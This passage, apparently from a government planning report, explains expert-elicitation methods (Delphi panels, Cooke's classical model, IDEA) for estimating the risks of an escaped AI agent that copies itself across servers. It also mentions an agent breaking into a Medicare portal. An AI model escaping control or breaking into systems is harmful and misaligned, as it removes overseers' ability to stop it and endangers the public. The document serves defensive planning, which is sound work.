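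The hawkishness scores from the Cold War aren't a guide to how officials would view an escaped AI agent, because the survey covered topics such as communism, military force and the Vietnam War. Someone with a very high score might be more worried about the agent than anyone else, or might see it as a weapon the country needs to have first.

Planners can measure the two attitudes separately with a version of Friedman's paired questions. In a rehearsal, they could give every official the same technical report about an escaped agent, but tell half that the agent came from an ally's company and half that it came from a rival's. Each official would estimate the chance that somebody ordered the break-in, and the chance that the agent will do serious harm if nobody stops it. The two groups could reasonably differ on the first question, but their answers to the second should be close because the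 code is the same, unless officials expect the rival's company to be slower to help. A large gap on the second question would suggest that officials' opinion of the country is influencing their estimate of the danger from the agent.

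## Running a Delphi panel

A Delphi panel pools its members' knowledge without a meeting. Members answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. A committee also pools its members' knowledge, but it lets rank, confidence and shared biases influence the answer.

The Delphi method comes from RAND and is named after the Greek oracle, though Norman Dalkey admitted in *The Delphi Method* (1969) that there was little oracular about it. According to *The Delphi Technique*, its first notable use was a US Air Force project in which experts considered bombing strategies from the viewpoint of Soviet planners. Like the writers of an AI playbook, those experts had no record of past cases to consult. In 1953, Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced the central idea of sending experts a summary of the group's answers and asking them to answer again.

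### The procedure

A planner may want to know whether suspending a developer's service would disable the copies of an escaped agent. No single specialist can answer this. The developer's engineers know whether the copies still depend on the company's servers, a cloud engineer knows how the copies might run elsewhere, and a police investigator knows how quickly foreign hosting companies respond.

The planner starts by recruiting the panel. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) recommends between five and 20 experts from different specialities, because people with the same training tend to have the same blind spots. Experiments with panels of three to 11 people found no clear difference in accuracy between sizes, so adding a missing speciality matters more than adding a tenth engineer.

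In the classical version, panellists spend the opening round listing the factors they think matter, and the organiser turns the lists into a questionnaire. This stops the planner's assumptions from limiting the answers, but most organisers skip this round to save time. The questions also need precise wording. Rowe and Wright cite a 1940 survey in which 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% believed in it to the extent of letting radicals hold meetings. A planner who asks whether a suspension would "work" will get similarly ambiguous answers, so it is better to ask whether the suspension would disable at least 95% of the copies within 24 hours.

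Each panellist then answers alone and gives a reason. The organiser sends everyone the median, the range that contains the middle half of the answers, and the reasons, all without names. A junior engineer's argument can then count for as much as a general's. Dalkey noted that the person who talks most has a strong influence on a meeting, although how much people talk has little to do with their knowledge. Sending everything through an organiser also keeps out the departmental quarrels that take up much of a real meeting, but it gives the organiser considerable power. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, part of a forecasting textbook, points out that the experts rely on the organiser to pass on important information because they never meet. A careless summary could leave out a crucial argument, so panellists should be able to read the original comments.

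Panellists now revise their answers or keep them. Anonymity helps here as well, because nobody loses face by changing their mind.

The organiser should decide in advance when to stop, usually once the answers are stable, which generally takes about three rounds. Without a rule, an organiser can keep going until the panel produces a convenient answer. Rowe and Wright warn against adding rounds to force a consensus when experts have good grounds to differ. People also drop out with each extra round. The result is the median or mean of the final answers, weighted equally. Equal weights are a sensible default because people's ratings of their own expertise don't reliably predict their accuracy. Scores on test questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn, are a better basis for unequal weights.

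### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round panel on 24 AI risks in September, October and November 2025. They accepted people with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Of 826 people they invited by email or through colleagues' nominations, 163 (20%) took part. The others came through a public form and professional networks, for which a response rate can't be calculated. In all, 272 experts from 37 countries took part and 214 (79%) finished all three rounds, whereas about half the specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament dropped out.

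Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Before revising their answers, they saw charts of the group's ratings, AI-written summaries of the comments, and the comments themselves.

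The panel estimated that if companies and governments carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for cyberattacks and weapons. If companies and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective measures, both estimates fell to 12%. Five risks stayed above 10% even then, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

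These figures are means, so a few very high answers can raise them a lot. If nine panellists say 2% and one says 90%, the mean is 10.8%, although the typical answer is 2%. The risks also overlap, so adding up the figures would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, which the panel did not estimate. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

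"Catastrophe" was also a broad category that included mass deaths, huge financial losses, and comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy. One panellist argued that false information would easily reach this level because scams already cost the world well over $20 billion a year. The panellist had apparently spread the $100 billion threshold over five years. That is a reasonable reading of the scale, but a minister can't declare an emergency over five years of ordinary fraud. Another panellist using the same scale may have had a pandemic in mind. A playbook needs the probability of a particular event, but these answers mix sudden disasters with slow damage.

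Saeri and colleagues list several reasons for caution. They chose specialists rather than forecasters with a record of accuracy. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each panellist rated only their own subjects, which may be the ones that worry them most. The 10% threshold is only a convenient level for comparison, and small changes to the definitions could move some risks across it.

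The panel also overlaps with the people who write plans. Many panellists are among the paper's 188 authors, who include Greg Sadler, who called for an Australian AI crisis plan, and Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who helped write the six-level warning scale. A planner who treats the panel, the Australian proposal and the scale as three independent opinions may be counting some people twice.

### Where the panel still disagreed

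The researchers have published their data, but their paper gives no figures for how far answers moved between rounds. The comments show that some people did change their answers. One raised their rating of governments' responsibility after further reflection, arguing that market incentives had failed to prevent biased AI. Someone else insisted that every kind of organisation was highly vulnerable to false information, while admitting that this might not be the consensus. The survey also filled in people's earlier answers for them, which saved time but made it easiest to leave those answers unchanged.

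The team counted experts as agreeing on vulnerability or responsibility when at least 90% of ratings were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were exactly on it. (The paper's supplement gives the second figure as 50%.) By this definition, experts agreed in 81% of cases where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about the extremes.

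Some of that pattern may come from arithmetic. If the median is 5 on a scale that stops at 5, more than half of the panel must have chosen 5, so the 50% condition is always met. A median of 3 does not guarantee this. Planners who use such a rule should also publish the full spread of answers.

The team used no consensus rule for severity because each person had given a whole set of probabilities. The typical expected harm was close to "substantial", the middle level. Experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on a catastrophe, especially for subjects without historical records, including AI systems that pursue their own goals. So after three rounds of feedback, disagreement was still greatest on the kind of question a playbook most needs to answer.

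Saeri's team regards disagreement about who is vulnerable as largely empirical, because better evidence on who is exposed could settle it. They treat disagreement about who is responsible as normative. For example, whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for harm done by its customers' AI agents depends on how much blame a distant cause deserves, which more data won't settle.

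The survey mixed questions of fact with questions of value. The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, but asked panellists for a single rating. Whether a cloud company can cut off an AI agent is a question of fact, and whether it should is a question of value. Two panellists could agree on both and still give different ratings because they weighted them differently. Playbook writers should ask the panel who could cut off the computing power within an hour, and leave ministers to decide who must do so.

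The meaning of "vulnerable" also caused some confusion. One panellist objected to calling users highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems, because users suffer the harm but developers are the ones exposed to attack. The organiser could have settled this dispute over wording between rounds.

### Does Delphi make answers more accurate?

In 1968 Dalkey and colleagues tested the method on students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. They asked questions whose answers the students didn't know but could estimate, such as how many telephones there were in Africa in 1965. The students' first answers to a question often differed by a factor of 10,000. After they saw the group's median and the middle range of its answers, the new median was more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51 and unchanged on 80. When one experiment asked people to think again without feedback, nine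 answers improved and nine got worse.

The answers moved towards each other much more than towards the truth. Dalkey compared this to two forces, a strong pull towards the group's median and a weaker one towards the correct answer. In an invented example, five experts put the chance of serious harm from an escaped agent at 1%, 2%, 4%, 20% and 60%. If everybody moves halfway to the median of 4%, the answers become 2.5%, 3%, 4%, 12% and 32%. The range halves and the median stays the same, so the panel looks more certain although it has learned nothing. If everybody moves all the way to 4%, a minister whose threshold for acting is 5% will get unanimous advice to wait.

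In Dalkey's experiments, groups whose first answers were far apart tended to be further from the truth. Feedback brought the answers closer together, but the errors were larger than one would expect from the narrower spread, and Dalkey concluded that the groups had converged too much. A planner should therefore judge a panel's uncertainty from its first round as well as its last.

Conformity can still improve a group's answers. The students who kept their answers were usually more accurate to begin with than those who changed them, so the group improved as the less accurate students moved towards the rest. This works only if the people who hold firm know more. Among officials as overconfident as those Friedman tested, they may be more confident without being more accurate.

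Rowe and Wright reviewed the studies that compared Delphi with other ways of using a group. Delphi was more accurate than averaging separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. It was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Their earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured methods, such as estimate-talk-estimate, in which people discuss their estimates in person but make the final ones alone.

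The tallies overstate the evidence. They count wins without measuring their size, and only five of the 12 studies that favoured Delphi over averages found a significant improvement. The other seven found a smaller or conditional one. In one of those seven, panels became more accurate at predicting when an event would happen but not whether it would. In another, panels improved on questions in their own field and got worse on others. Both results are discouraging for a panel on AI catastrophe, where the main question is whether one will happen and nobody has much relevant experience.

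Most participants in the experiments were students answering factual questions under a simplified version of the method. Real experts have more to tell one another, so the experiments may underestimate what Delphi can do. McKiernan (2007) cites a promising case from outside the laboratory, in which a company's Delphi forecast of a new product's sales was within 4–5%, compared with about 20% for traditional unstructured forecasts. But one sales forecast is weak evidence of how well Delphi would work in emergencies.

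Seeing other people's reasons seems to help people change their minds in the right direction. In Rowe and Wright's own 1996 experiment, people who received one another's reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who received only averages or nothing. Their changes tended to move them towards the correct answer, while changes in the other groups did not tend to be improvements. Dalkey had found no benefit from reasons, but he had asked only the people with unusual answers to give them, and his questions were about facts, such as telephones in Africa, that left little to argue about. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend asking everyone for reasons, because people can give the same number for different reasons.

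### Language models as panellists

A human panel with three rounds usually takes three or four months. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, propose replacing the people with language models. They give five copies of a model different roles, such as malware specialist or threat analyst, and another copy organises the panel and summarises the answers. Repeating one human panel's ransomware study this way with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took about 11 minutes and cost $11.

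The researchers first tested whether the models could estimate something with a known answer. They showed the models how well various AI agents had done on tests of hacking skill and had them predict the score of an agent they hadn't been shown. The predictions of GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the average score gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tests, the predictions became much worse, which suggests that the models were using relevant knowledge.

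But this test used only one round, so it did not test whether exchanging reasons improves the models' estimates. It shows that the models can make good estimates from a table of similar cases, but no such table exists for an AI emergency. The models' stated ranges contained the correct answer in only 39% to 80% of cases.

The researchers then compared models with human panels on questions without known answers. In a study of how much AI would help people write malware, two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by only 5.0. On other questions the models were far apart. For example, the human experts estimated that 30 criminal groups would carry out a kind of ransomware attack if they had a very capable AI, while GPT-5.1 estimated 27 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated 175. Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that agreement with people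 is only supporting evidence, since the experts could be wrong too.

The five roles also added little variety. After one exchange of views, different roles played by the same model differed by 0.5 points, while the same role played by different models differed by 4.4 points. As with AI forecasting systems that share a model, a planner would learn more by asking five unrelated models for one estimate each than by asking five panellists built on the same model.

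The clearest failure came from an ambiguous question about the size of ransoms. Victims who paid a ransom paid $550,000 on average, but only 30% paid, so the average over all victims was $165,000. The question was about the $550,000 figure, but four of the five panellists in each model's panel started from $165,000. In the Claude panel, the panellist that had understood the question estimated $575,000. It then saw the others' answers, described itself as an outlier and cut its estimate to $275,000. The equivalent panellist in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others had read the question differently. When the researchers reworded the question, every panellist started from $550,000.

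The Claude panellists mentioned the $165,000 only in their internal reasoning, not in the explanations they gave the panel, so a planner who read only the explanations would have missed the mistake. The human experts in the original ransomware study also moved their estimates towards the panel's average, but fewer than one in 100 of their explanations mentioned the average or the feedback.

Newer models may estimate better, but these tests still would not show that they are right about an event without precedent. For now, a panel of language models seems most useful for trying out the questionnaire. A planner could run one in an afternoon and fix any questions that the models interpret differently before asking busy people. The panel could also show which estimates are sensitive to new evidence. When the researchers added recent measurements to a study of melting ice sheets, GPT-5.1's estimates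 of sea-level rise fell by 11% to 28%.

### Bad panels and suitable questions

A panel is probably badly run if the organiser can't say how many people refused to take part, or keeps adding rounds until the answers agree. It is also a warning sign if the final range of estimates is much narrower than the first but nobody has offered a new argument. Planners can check for this by asking everyone who changes an estimate which argument persuaded them. If most people can only point to the group's average, the first-round answers deserve more weight. People with unusual estimates should also get to explain how they read the question, because they may be the only ones who read it correctly.

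Even a good panel suits only some of the questions in a playbook.

| Playbook question | Use a Delphi panel? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which warning signs might appear before an agent copies itself? | Yes | Specialists know different signs, and an open first round can find ones the planner missed |
| Would a suspension disable copies on outside servers? | Yes, alongside drills | Several people each know part of the answer |
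| How likely is serious harm if nobody acts? | Only for the range and the reasons | Experts disagree most here, and a narrower range may reflect conformity |
| How many cancelled operations should a country accept? | No | This is a value choice |
| Has the agent reached another network tonight? | No | Engineers can check the logs faster |

Dalkey thought that Delphi might also work for value judgments, since people willingly divide points among an organisation's goals, but was unsure whether such answers could be correct in any sense. Some evidence also suggested that feedback hardly changes people's answers when they are saying how they feel about something. If a panel stays evenly divided after reading everyone's reasons, the planner should check whether the question contains a value choice.

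Estimates also go out of date. Saeri's panel gave its last answers in November 2025, seven months before an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal. A playbook could require the organiser to ask the same people the same questions once a year and after any serious incident, starting with a new first round so that nobody sees the old answers before giving new ones.

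## Weighting experts by how they do on test questions

A Delphi panel normally gives every member an equal say, so an overconfident engineer moves the result as much as a careful one. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for distinguishing between them, which he called the classical model. The organiser adds test questions to the questions the plan needs answered, and experts who do well on the test questions get more weight on the others. The classical model is the best-known form of structured expert judgment, in which experts give probabilities under a fixed protocol.

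### Cooke's model step by step

Suppose the writers of a playbook want to know how many hours copies of an escaped agent would keep running after a suspension. Nobody can look that up, but the organiser could find out how long hosting companies took to remove ten criminal websites after police complained last year, and use those ten delays as test questions.

For each question, test or real, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. An expert who answers 10, 40 and 80 hours is 90% sure that the true answer lies between 10 and 80. The three values split the scale into four ranges. Over many questions, a perfectly calibrated expert's ranges would contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

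The organiser counts how many true answers fell in each of the expert's four ranges and turns the counts into a calibration score. Calleo (2026) sets out the calculation in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. For each range, let *s* be the share of true answers that fell in it and *p* the share expected from a perfectly calibrated expert. The mismatch is *T* = 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *N* is the number of test questions and the sum runs over the four ranges. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least that large by chance. The organiser gets it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of ranges. This approximation is rough with only ten questions.

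If the true answers to ten questions fall 1, 4, 4, 1 across an expert's ranges, the two outer ranges each contribute 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.069, and the two inner ranges each contribute 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.047. The total is 0.044, so *T* is 20 × 0.044 = 0.89 and the calibration score is about 0.83. This is the best possible score with ten questions, because a perfect match would require half an answer in each outer range. If the answers fall 4, 1, 1, 4 instead, *T* is 27.3.

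| True answers in the four ranges | Answers outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 0.002 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 8 | 0.000005 |

Calibration alone would favour an expert who gives very wide ranges to be safe, so Cooke added an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the organiser takes the smallest interval that contains the true answer and every expert's values, and extends it by 10% at each end. The information score is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*), averaged over the questions, where *p* is the probability assigned to each of the expert's four ranges and *r* is the share of the extended interval that the range covers. If the extended interval is 0 to 100 hours, the expert who said 10, 40 and 80 gets 0.13, and one who said 35, 40 and 45 gets 1.76.

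An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, scaled so that the weights add up to one. If the cautious expert has the 1, 4, 4, 1 record and the precise one has 4, 1, 1, 4, the products are 0.11 and 0.000009, so the precise expert gets about 1/12,000 of the weight. Precision can't make up for bad calibration, because information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of about ten, while calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands. The forecast for the real question is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

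Organisers usually give no weight to experts who score below a cut-off. They choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions, which often leaves one or two experts with all the weight.

### Do the weights beat a plain average?

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, paid for by clients such as the British government and the US Department of Homeland Security, on subjects ranging from bioterrorism to Asian carp in Lake Erie. Weighting experts by performance did better than weighting them equally in 32 of the 33 studies, but the reviewers checked the weights on the same questions used to set them.

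A fairer check leaves out some of the test questions when setting the weights. With ten questions, the reviewers set the weights using eight, scored the combined forecast on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. On this check, performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the check to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights won in 42. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about once in five million tries.

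The gain from performance weights came from narrower ranges. On the hidden questions, the weighted forecasts were much more informative than the equally weighted ones but slightly worse calibrated, with an average calibration score of 0.43 against 0.54. A minister whose threshold is 5% would find a range of 6% to 15% more useful than one of 1% to 40%, provided the narrower range is well calibrated. The gain was also larger when the panel included a very good expert. Where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, performance weights roughly doubled the combined score, and elsewhere they raised it by only about a fifth.

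Planners can get some of the benefit without any test questions. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The experts' middle values averaged 533, but the median of their combined distributions was close to 200 with or without performance weights. Across 570 such questions, the typical error from averaging middle values was 1.46 times as large as from combining distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as from combining them with performance weights. The 1.65 probably overstates the advantage of performance weights, since the weights seem to come from the same questions. A planner who has no time to write test questions should still ask each expert for a low, middle and high value instead of a single estimate.

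### What the critics found

Cooke invented the model and co-wrote both reviews, but the data are public and others have tested the model. Its best-known critic, Robert Clemen of Duke University, asked in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008) whether the method works on new questions and whether it encourages experts to report what they believe.

Clemen hid one test question at a time and found that performance weights won in nine of 14 studies. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five. Cooke's *Response to discussants* (2008) split the test questions of 13 larger studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons.

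Cooke also argued that hiding one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. For example, if a coin has landed heads and tails equally often, two experts who put the chance of heads at 80% and 20% deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If a tester hides one of the tails, the remaining record has an extra head, so the first expert looks four times as good as the second and the combined forecast of heads rises to 68%, even though the hidden answer is tails. Hiding a head lowers the forecast to 32%, which is just as far off. This is a flaw in Clemen's test, though it doesn't prove that Clemen's conclusion was wrong.

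Clemen's critics had a problem too. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Cooke's early comparisons judged the combined forecasts by calibration times information, the same formula that sets the weights. Later reviews hold back some of the questions but keep the formula. Calleo used a different measure of accuracy in a simulation with eight experts and 20 test questions. Weights with an optimised cut-off had errors 94% to 101% as large as those from equal weights, which is little or no improvement, while weights without a cut-off had errors 81% to 87% as large. A planner who uses Cooke's method should therefore probably skip the cut-off, since badly overconfident experts get almost no weight even without it.

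Clemen's second question, about honest reporting, led Cooke to an example that shows what the calibration score leaves out. Two forecasters each give the chance of rain on 1,000 days, and each says 5% on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first, the share of days with rain exactly matches the forecast at every level. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second has the better Brier score (0.08 against 0.17, where lower is better) but very poor calibration. Cooke takes this as a reason not to use scores like Brier's for weighting. But a duty officer sorting alerts would much rather have the second forecaster, and a minister might too. The Canadian intelligence analysts whose forecasts Mandel and Barnes checked were a little like the second forecaster, cautious but nearly always on the right side of 50%.

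The classical model also assumes that some experts are consistently better than others at judging uncertainty. If the differences were luck, equal weights would be as good as any. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021), in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, tested this "random expert hypothesis" with 44 studies. For each question, they randomly reassigned the experts' answers, so a made-up expert might have one person's answer to the first question and another's to the second. They created 1,000 of these scrambled panels per study. In 16 of the 44 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than at least 95% of the scrambled panels' averages. Luck alone would produce about two such studies.

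In the 2020 update, the real panels differed from the scrambled ones more clearly in their worst scores than in their best. Among the 17 studies that asked for five values instead of three, the best scores were not significantly better than chance would produce. The test therefore seems more reliable for identifying experts to ignore than for identifying the single expert to trust.

Even if the hypothesis is false, a planner still doesn't know whether the same experts will do well later or on a different kind of question. The shuffle shows only that experts who did well on some questions did well on others in the same session. Someone who was tired all day would also do consistently badly, and might be fine a month later.

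### The Montserrat volcano

Volcanologists in the Caribbean had seen both a failure to warn and a false alarm. According to ICTP lecture slides, 29,000 people died on Martinique in 1902 when political priorities took precedence. In 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe carried out a major evacuation, but no major eruption followed, and the scientists argued bitterly in public. In 1994 Willy Aspinall, a British specialist in volcanic risk, and Gordon Woo proposed using Cooke's model in the next crisis. In July 1995 the Soufrière Hills volcano on the island of Montserrat became active after about 400 quiet years.

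Aspinall tried the method at the start of the eruption. According to a case study for REF, the UK's assessment of university research, this was the first time anyone had used a formal elicitation in a live volcanic crisis. The volcanologists were weighted by their results on tests of how well they judged uncertainties. Aspinall preferred a cut-off low enough to leave every volcanologist with some weight. Cooke thought this was not really consistent with the theory, but conceded that it had worked well in practice.

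The questions had a fixed form, and a typical one in Aspinall (2013), *Expert Elicitation Case Histories*, asks for the probability of an event within the next year, given current conditions. The *Executive Summary* of a December 1997 assessment explains that expert judgment was needed because nobody could yet simulate most eruptions reliably. The panel included people who knew this volcano and people who knew others around the world.

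The analysts fed the volcanologists' distributions into a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values to see how often each outcome occurs. This produced a list of scenarios with odds and expected deaths. For example, a table from the Montserrat Volcano Observatory gives odds of 1 in 2,000 for a collapse of 100 million cubic metres of the lava dome, with hot flows running down the Belham valley and about 115 deaths. It gives the same odds for an explosion 30 times as powerful as a reference explosion, with 190 deaths, and odds of 1 in 1,000 for a fall of ash and rock, with 10 deaths.

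Officials who set alert levels and decided where people could live needed to know what an evacuation would achieve, so Aspinall's team ran the simulation with different evacuation strategies. For each strategy, they drew a curve showing the chance that deaths would exceed a given number. A minister could compare the curves to see roughly how many lives a larger evacuation would save. According to *Risk assessment case history the Soufriere Hills volcano Montserrat*, the scientific advisers then generally published whether the risk in the populated part of the island had gone up, gone down or stayed the same, and gave residents their own yearly chance of being killed by the volcano. The curves did not settle how much risk was acceptable, and Aspinall's slides leave that question open.

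*Risk assessment at the Soufrière Hills volcano, Montserrat* (Aspinall, Sparks and Wadge, 2009) reports that the eruption killed 21 people and led to the evacuation of about 60% of the island. The population fell from 11,000 to about 4,000, and losses had passed $1 billion by 2001. Nobody can say how many people would have died with a different method, or whether officials would have drawn the evacuation zones differently. Reviews of Cooke's model also leave out the Montserrat forecasts, because the same scientists sat on panel after panel and the reviewers needed independent panels. Montserrat is therefore good evidence that a government can use the method through a long emergency, but weak evidence that it led to better decisions.

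The volcano's advisers used Cooke's method from 1995 to 2018, but an AI emergency will probably move much faster, since an agent could copy itself to another server in minutes. The slow part of the method is the test, though, and the organiser can run that months in advance. During the emergency, a specialist whose weight is already on file only has to give three numbers.

### Letting the experts talk: the Sheffield and IDEA protocols

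In the simplest version of Cooke's method, the experts never discuss the questions, while in the Sheffield protocol a small group discusses them and is asked to agree. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes the steps. The experts first practise on a toy problem, then declare their interests and the evidence they are relying on. Each privately gives a lowest and highest plausible value, a median, and the two quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the probability. The facilitator displays everyone's distribution and the group discusses the differences. The experts then agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, though they can keep their own opinions.

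Williams and colleagues compared the Sheffield method with Cooke's method and equal weights while planning a clinical trial of a test for motor neurone disease. All three beat the individual experts, and Sheffield did best. The comparison used one panel on one medical subject, so it shows only that a well-run discussion can compete with scoring.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines the two. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe it in an OECD chapter on judging what AI can do. Experts answer the test questions and the real ones alone, meet with a facilitator, and then answer the real ones again alone. The organiser combines the second answers using weights from the test. The meeting is mainly meant to clear up misunderstandings about the questions, such as whether an average ransom includes victims who paid nothing, which confused the language models in Lorenz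 and Fritz's ransomware panels.

| | Do the experts talk? | Who decides the weights? | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooke** | Not necessarily | A test | Many numerical questions with good test questions available |
| **Delphi** | Only through the organiser | Everyone counts equally | Experts who are far apart or of very different rank |
| **IDEA** | Yes, between two private estimates | A test | Numerical questions that people could misread |
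| **Sheffield** | Yes, until they agree | The group, informally | A few complicated questions and a small group |

In one of the OECD team's studies, computer scientists rated whether AI could answer questions from a test for adults, met to discuss the ratings, and could then revise them, but nobody did. An organiser using IDEA should therefore collect the second estimates before the meeting ends.

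The Sheffield method seems the riskiest choice for a group of security officials, because a general can sway a discussion more easily than a calculation. But scoring may also put people off, since a senior official who learns that a junior analyst has 50 times as much weight may not take part again. Cooke argues in Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status, and a planner will have to explain this to senior, widely cited experts.

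### From benchmark scores to cyberattacks

AI developers test their models on benchmarks, but a government cannot tell from a benchmark score how much damage to expect. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capability scores should go into a risk model that estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. Most of them work at SaferAI, a research organisation that has used expert elicitation to link benchmark scores to estimates of harm from cyberattacks.

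In a SaferAI study described by Lorenz and Fritz, cybersecurity specialists estimated the chance that somebody would succeed in creating malware with a language model's help. The organisers told them that the chance without a model was 25%. The specialists made an estimate for each of five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking problems, assuming each time that the task was the hardest the model could solve. Their estimates, ordered from the easiest task to the hardest, form a curve that converts a benchmark result into a probability. When a developer releases a model that solves a harder task, the planner reads the new risk off the curve.

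The curve is easy to update, but the estimates behind it are shaky because they come from the malware study, whose two human panels disagreed widely. The tasks also measure only part of what an attacker needs. A criminal who can solve every task still has to choose a victim, get in without being noticed and collect the money.

SaferAI has since built nine models of AI-aided cyberattack that cover more of this path. Each breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. In an invented example, 30 criminal groups each attack ten companies a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected damage is 30 × 10 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $30 million a year. If AI raises the number of attacks per group to 15 and the success rate to 10%, the expected damage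 rises to $90 million a year.

Multiplying also compounds mistakes. If each of the four numbers is twice as high as it should be, the answer is 16 times as high as it should be. One extreme estimate can also distort the answer. In Lorenz and Fritz's repeat of a SaferAI ransomware study, using Claude Opus 4.1's high count of criminal groups instead of the human experts' count would by itself make the estimated damage almost six times as large.

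Still, the steps make disagreement easier to investigate. Two specialists who estimate $30 million and $500 million may find that they agree about everything except the number of groups. Police and security companies have counted such groups before, so an organiser can ask both specialists to predict the next count and see who is closer.

### Finding test questions for events without precedent

Cooke's method works best when the test questions closely resemble the real ones. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, which used the method for food poisoning, describes the ideal test question as one whose answer is unknown when the experts reply but will be known later. Williams and colleagues add that questions from the experts' own field are better than questions from a neighbouring one, though harder to write. Food poisoning experts can be asked to predict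 next year's figures, but no test question closely resembles asking how likely an escaped AI agent is to cause a disaster.

Planners can still find substitutes for parts of the problem.

| Playbook question | Possible test question | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| How fast would outside hosts remove an agent's copies? | How long did hosts take to remove criminal websites last year? | Fairly well, unless the agent resists removal |
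| Could the next model copy itself to another server? | Which tasks will new models complete in published tests over the next six months? | Well for ability, poorly for what a model does outside a test |
| How many organisations would need help after an agent breaks into outside systems? | How many such break-ins will companies report next quarter? | Moderately, because the count also depends on who reports |
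| How likely is serious harm if nobody acts? | None | Test questions can cover only the early steps |

Near-term capability results are the easiest to collect, since developers constantly publish new ones. In an afternoon, an organiser could have human specialists predict an AI agent's hidden benchmark score, as Lorenz and Fritz's language models did. Lorenz and Fritz let a poor result disqualify an estimator, but they don't take a good result as proof that its estimates of unseen risks are right. That seems right for people too, since the forecasters who did best on short-run questions in the 2022 tournament were no closer to one another about long-run risk.

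Incident counts are closer to a playbook's subject, but a new reporting law could double the count without any change in how AI agents behave. An expert who predicted the law could then score well without understanding agents. The organiser can reduce this problem by asking about a fixed group of companies that already report, or by asking what share of reported break-ins reached a live system.

An expert's errors on both kinds of question also tend to be correlated. If a new training method improves every model at once, an expert who underestimated it will miss on ten benchmark questions for the same reason. Calleo found this problem in three studies of political violence, terrorism, and oil and growth, where 18 to 21 test questions gave only as much information as about 11 to 13 independent ones. Under Calleo's assumptions, if the expert's errors on any two questions have a correlation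 of at least 0.5, adding more questions can never give more information than about seven independent ones would. An organiser with room for 15 questions should therefore mix benchmarks with takedown times, outages, reported break-ins and court cases.

The weights seem to work less well the more a panel resembles an AI panel. In the political violence study, all 15 experts who answered every test question were badly calibrated, with scores below 0.001, yet the optimised method gave one of them 98% of the weight. A 2018 panel on melting ice sheets, another subject with no close precedent, had 20 experts and 16 test questions. When reviewers recalculated the weights with every possible set of 13 questions, only eight experts ever received any weight, and for seven of them it ranged from none to all, depending on which three questions were left out.

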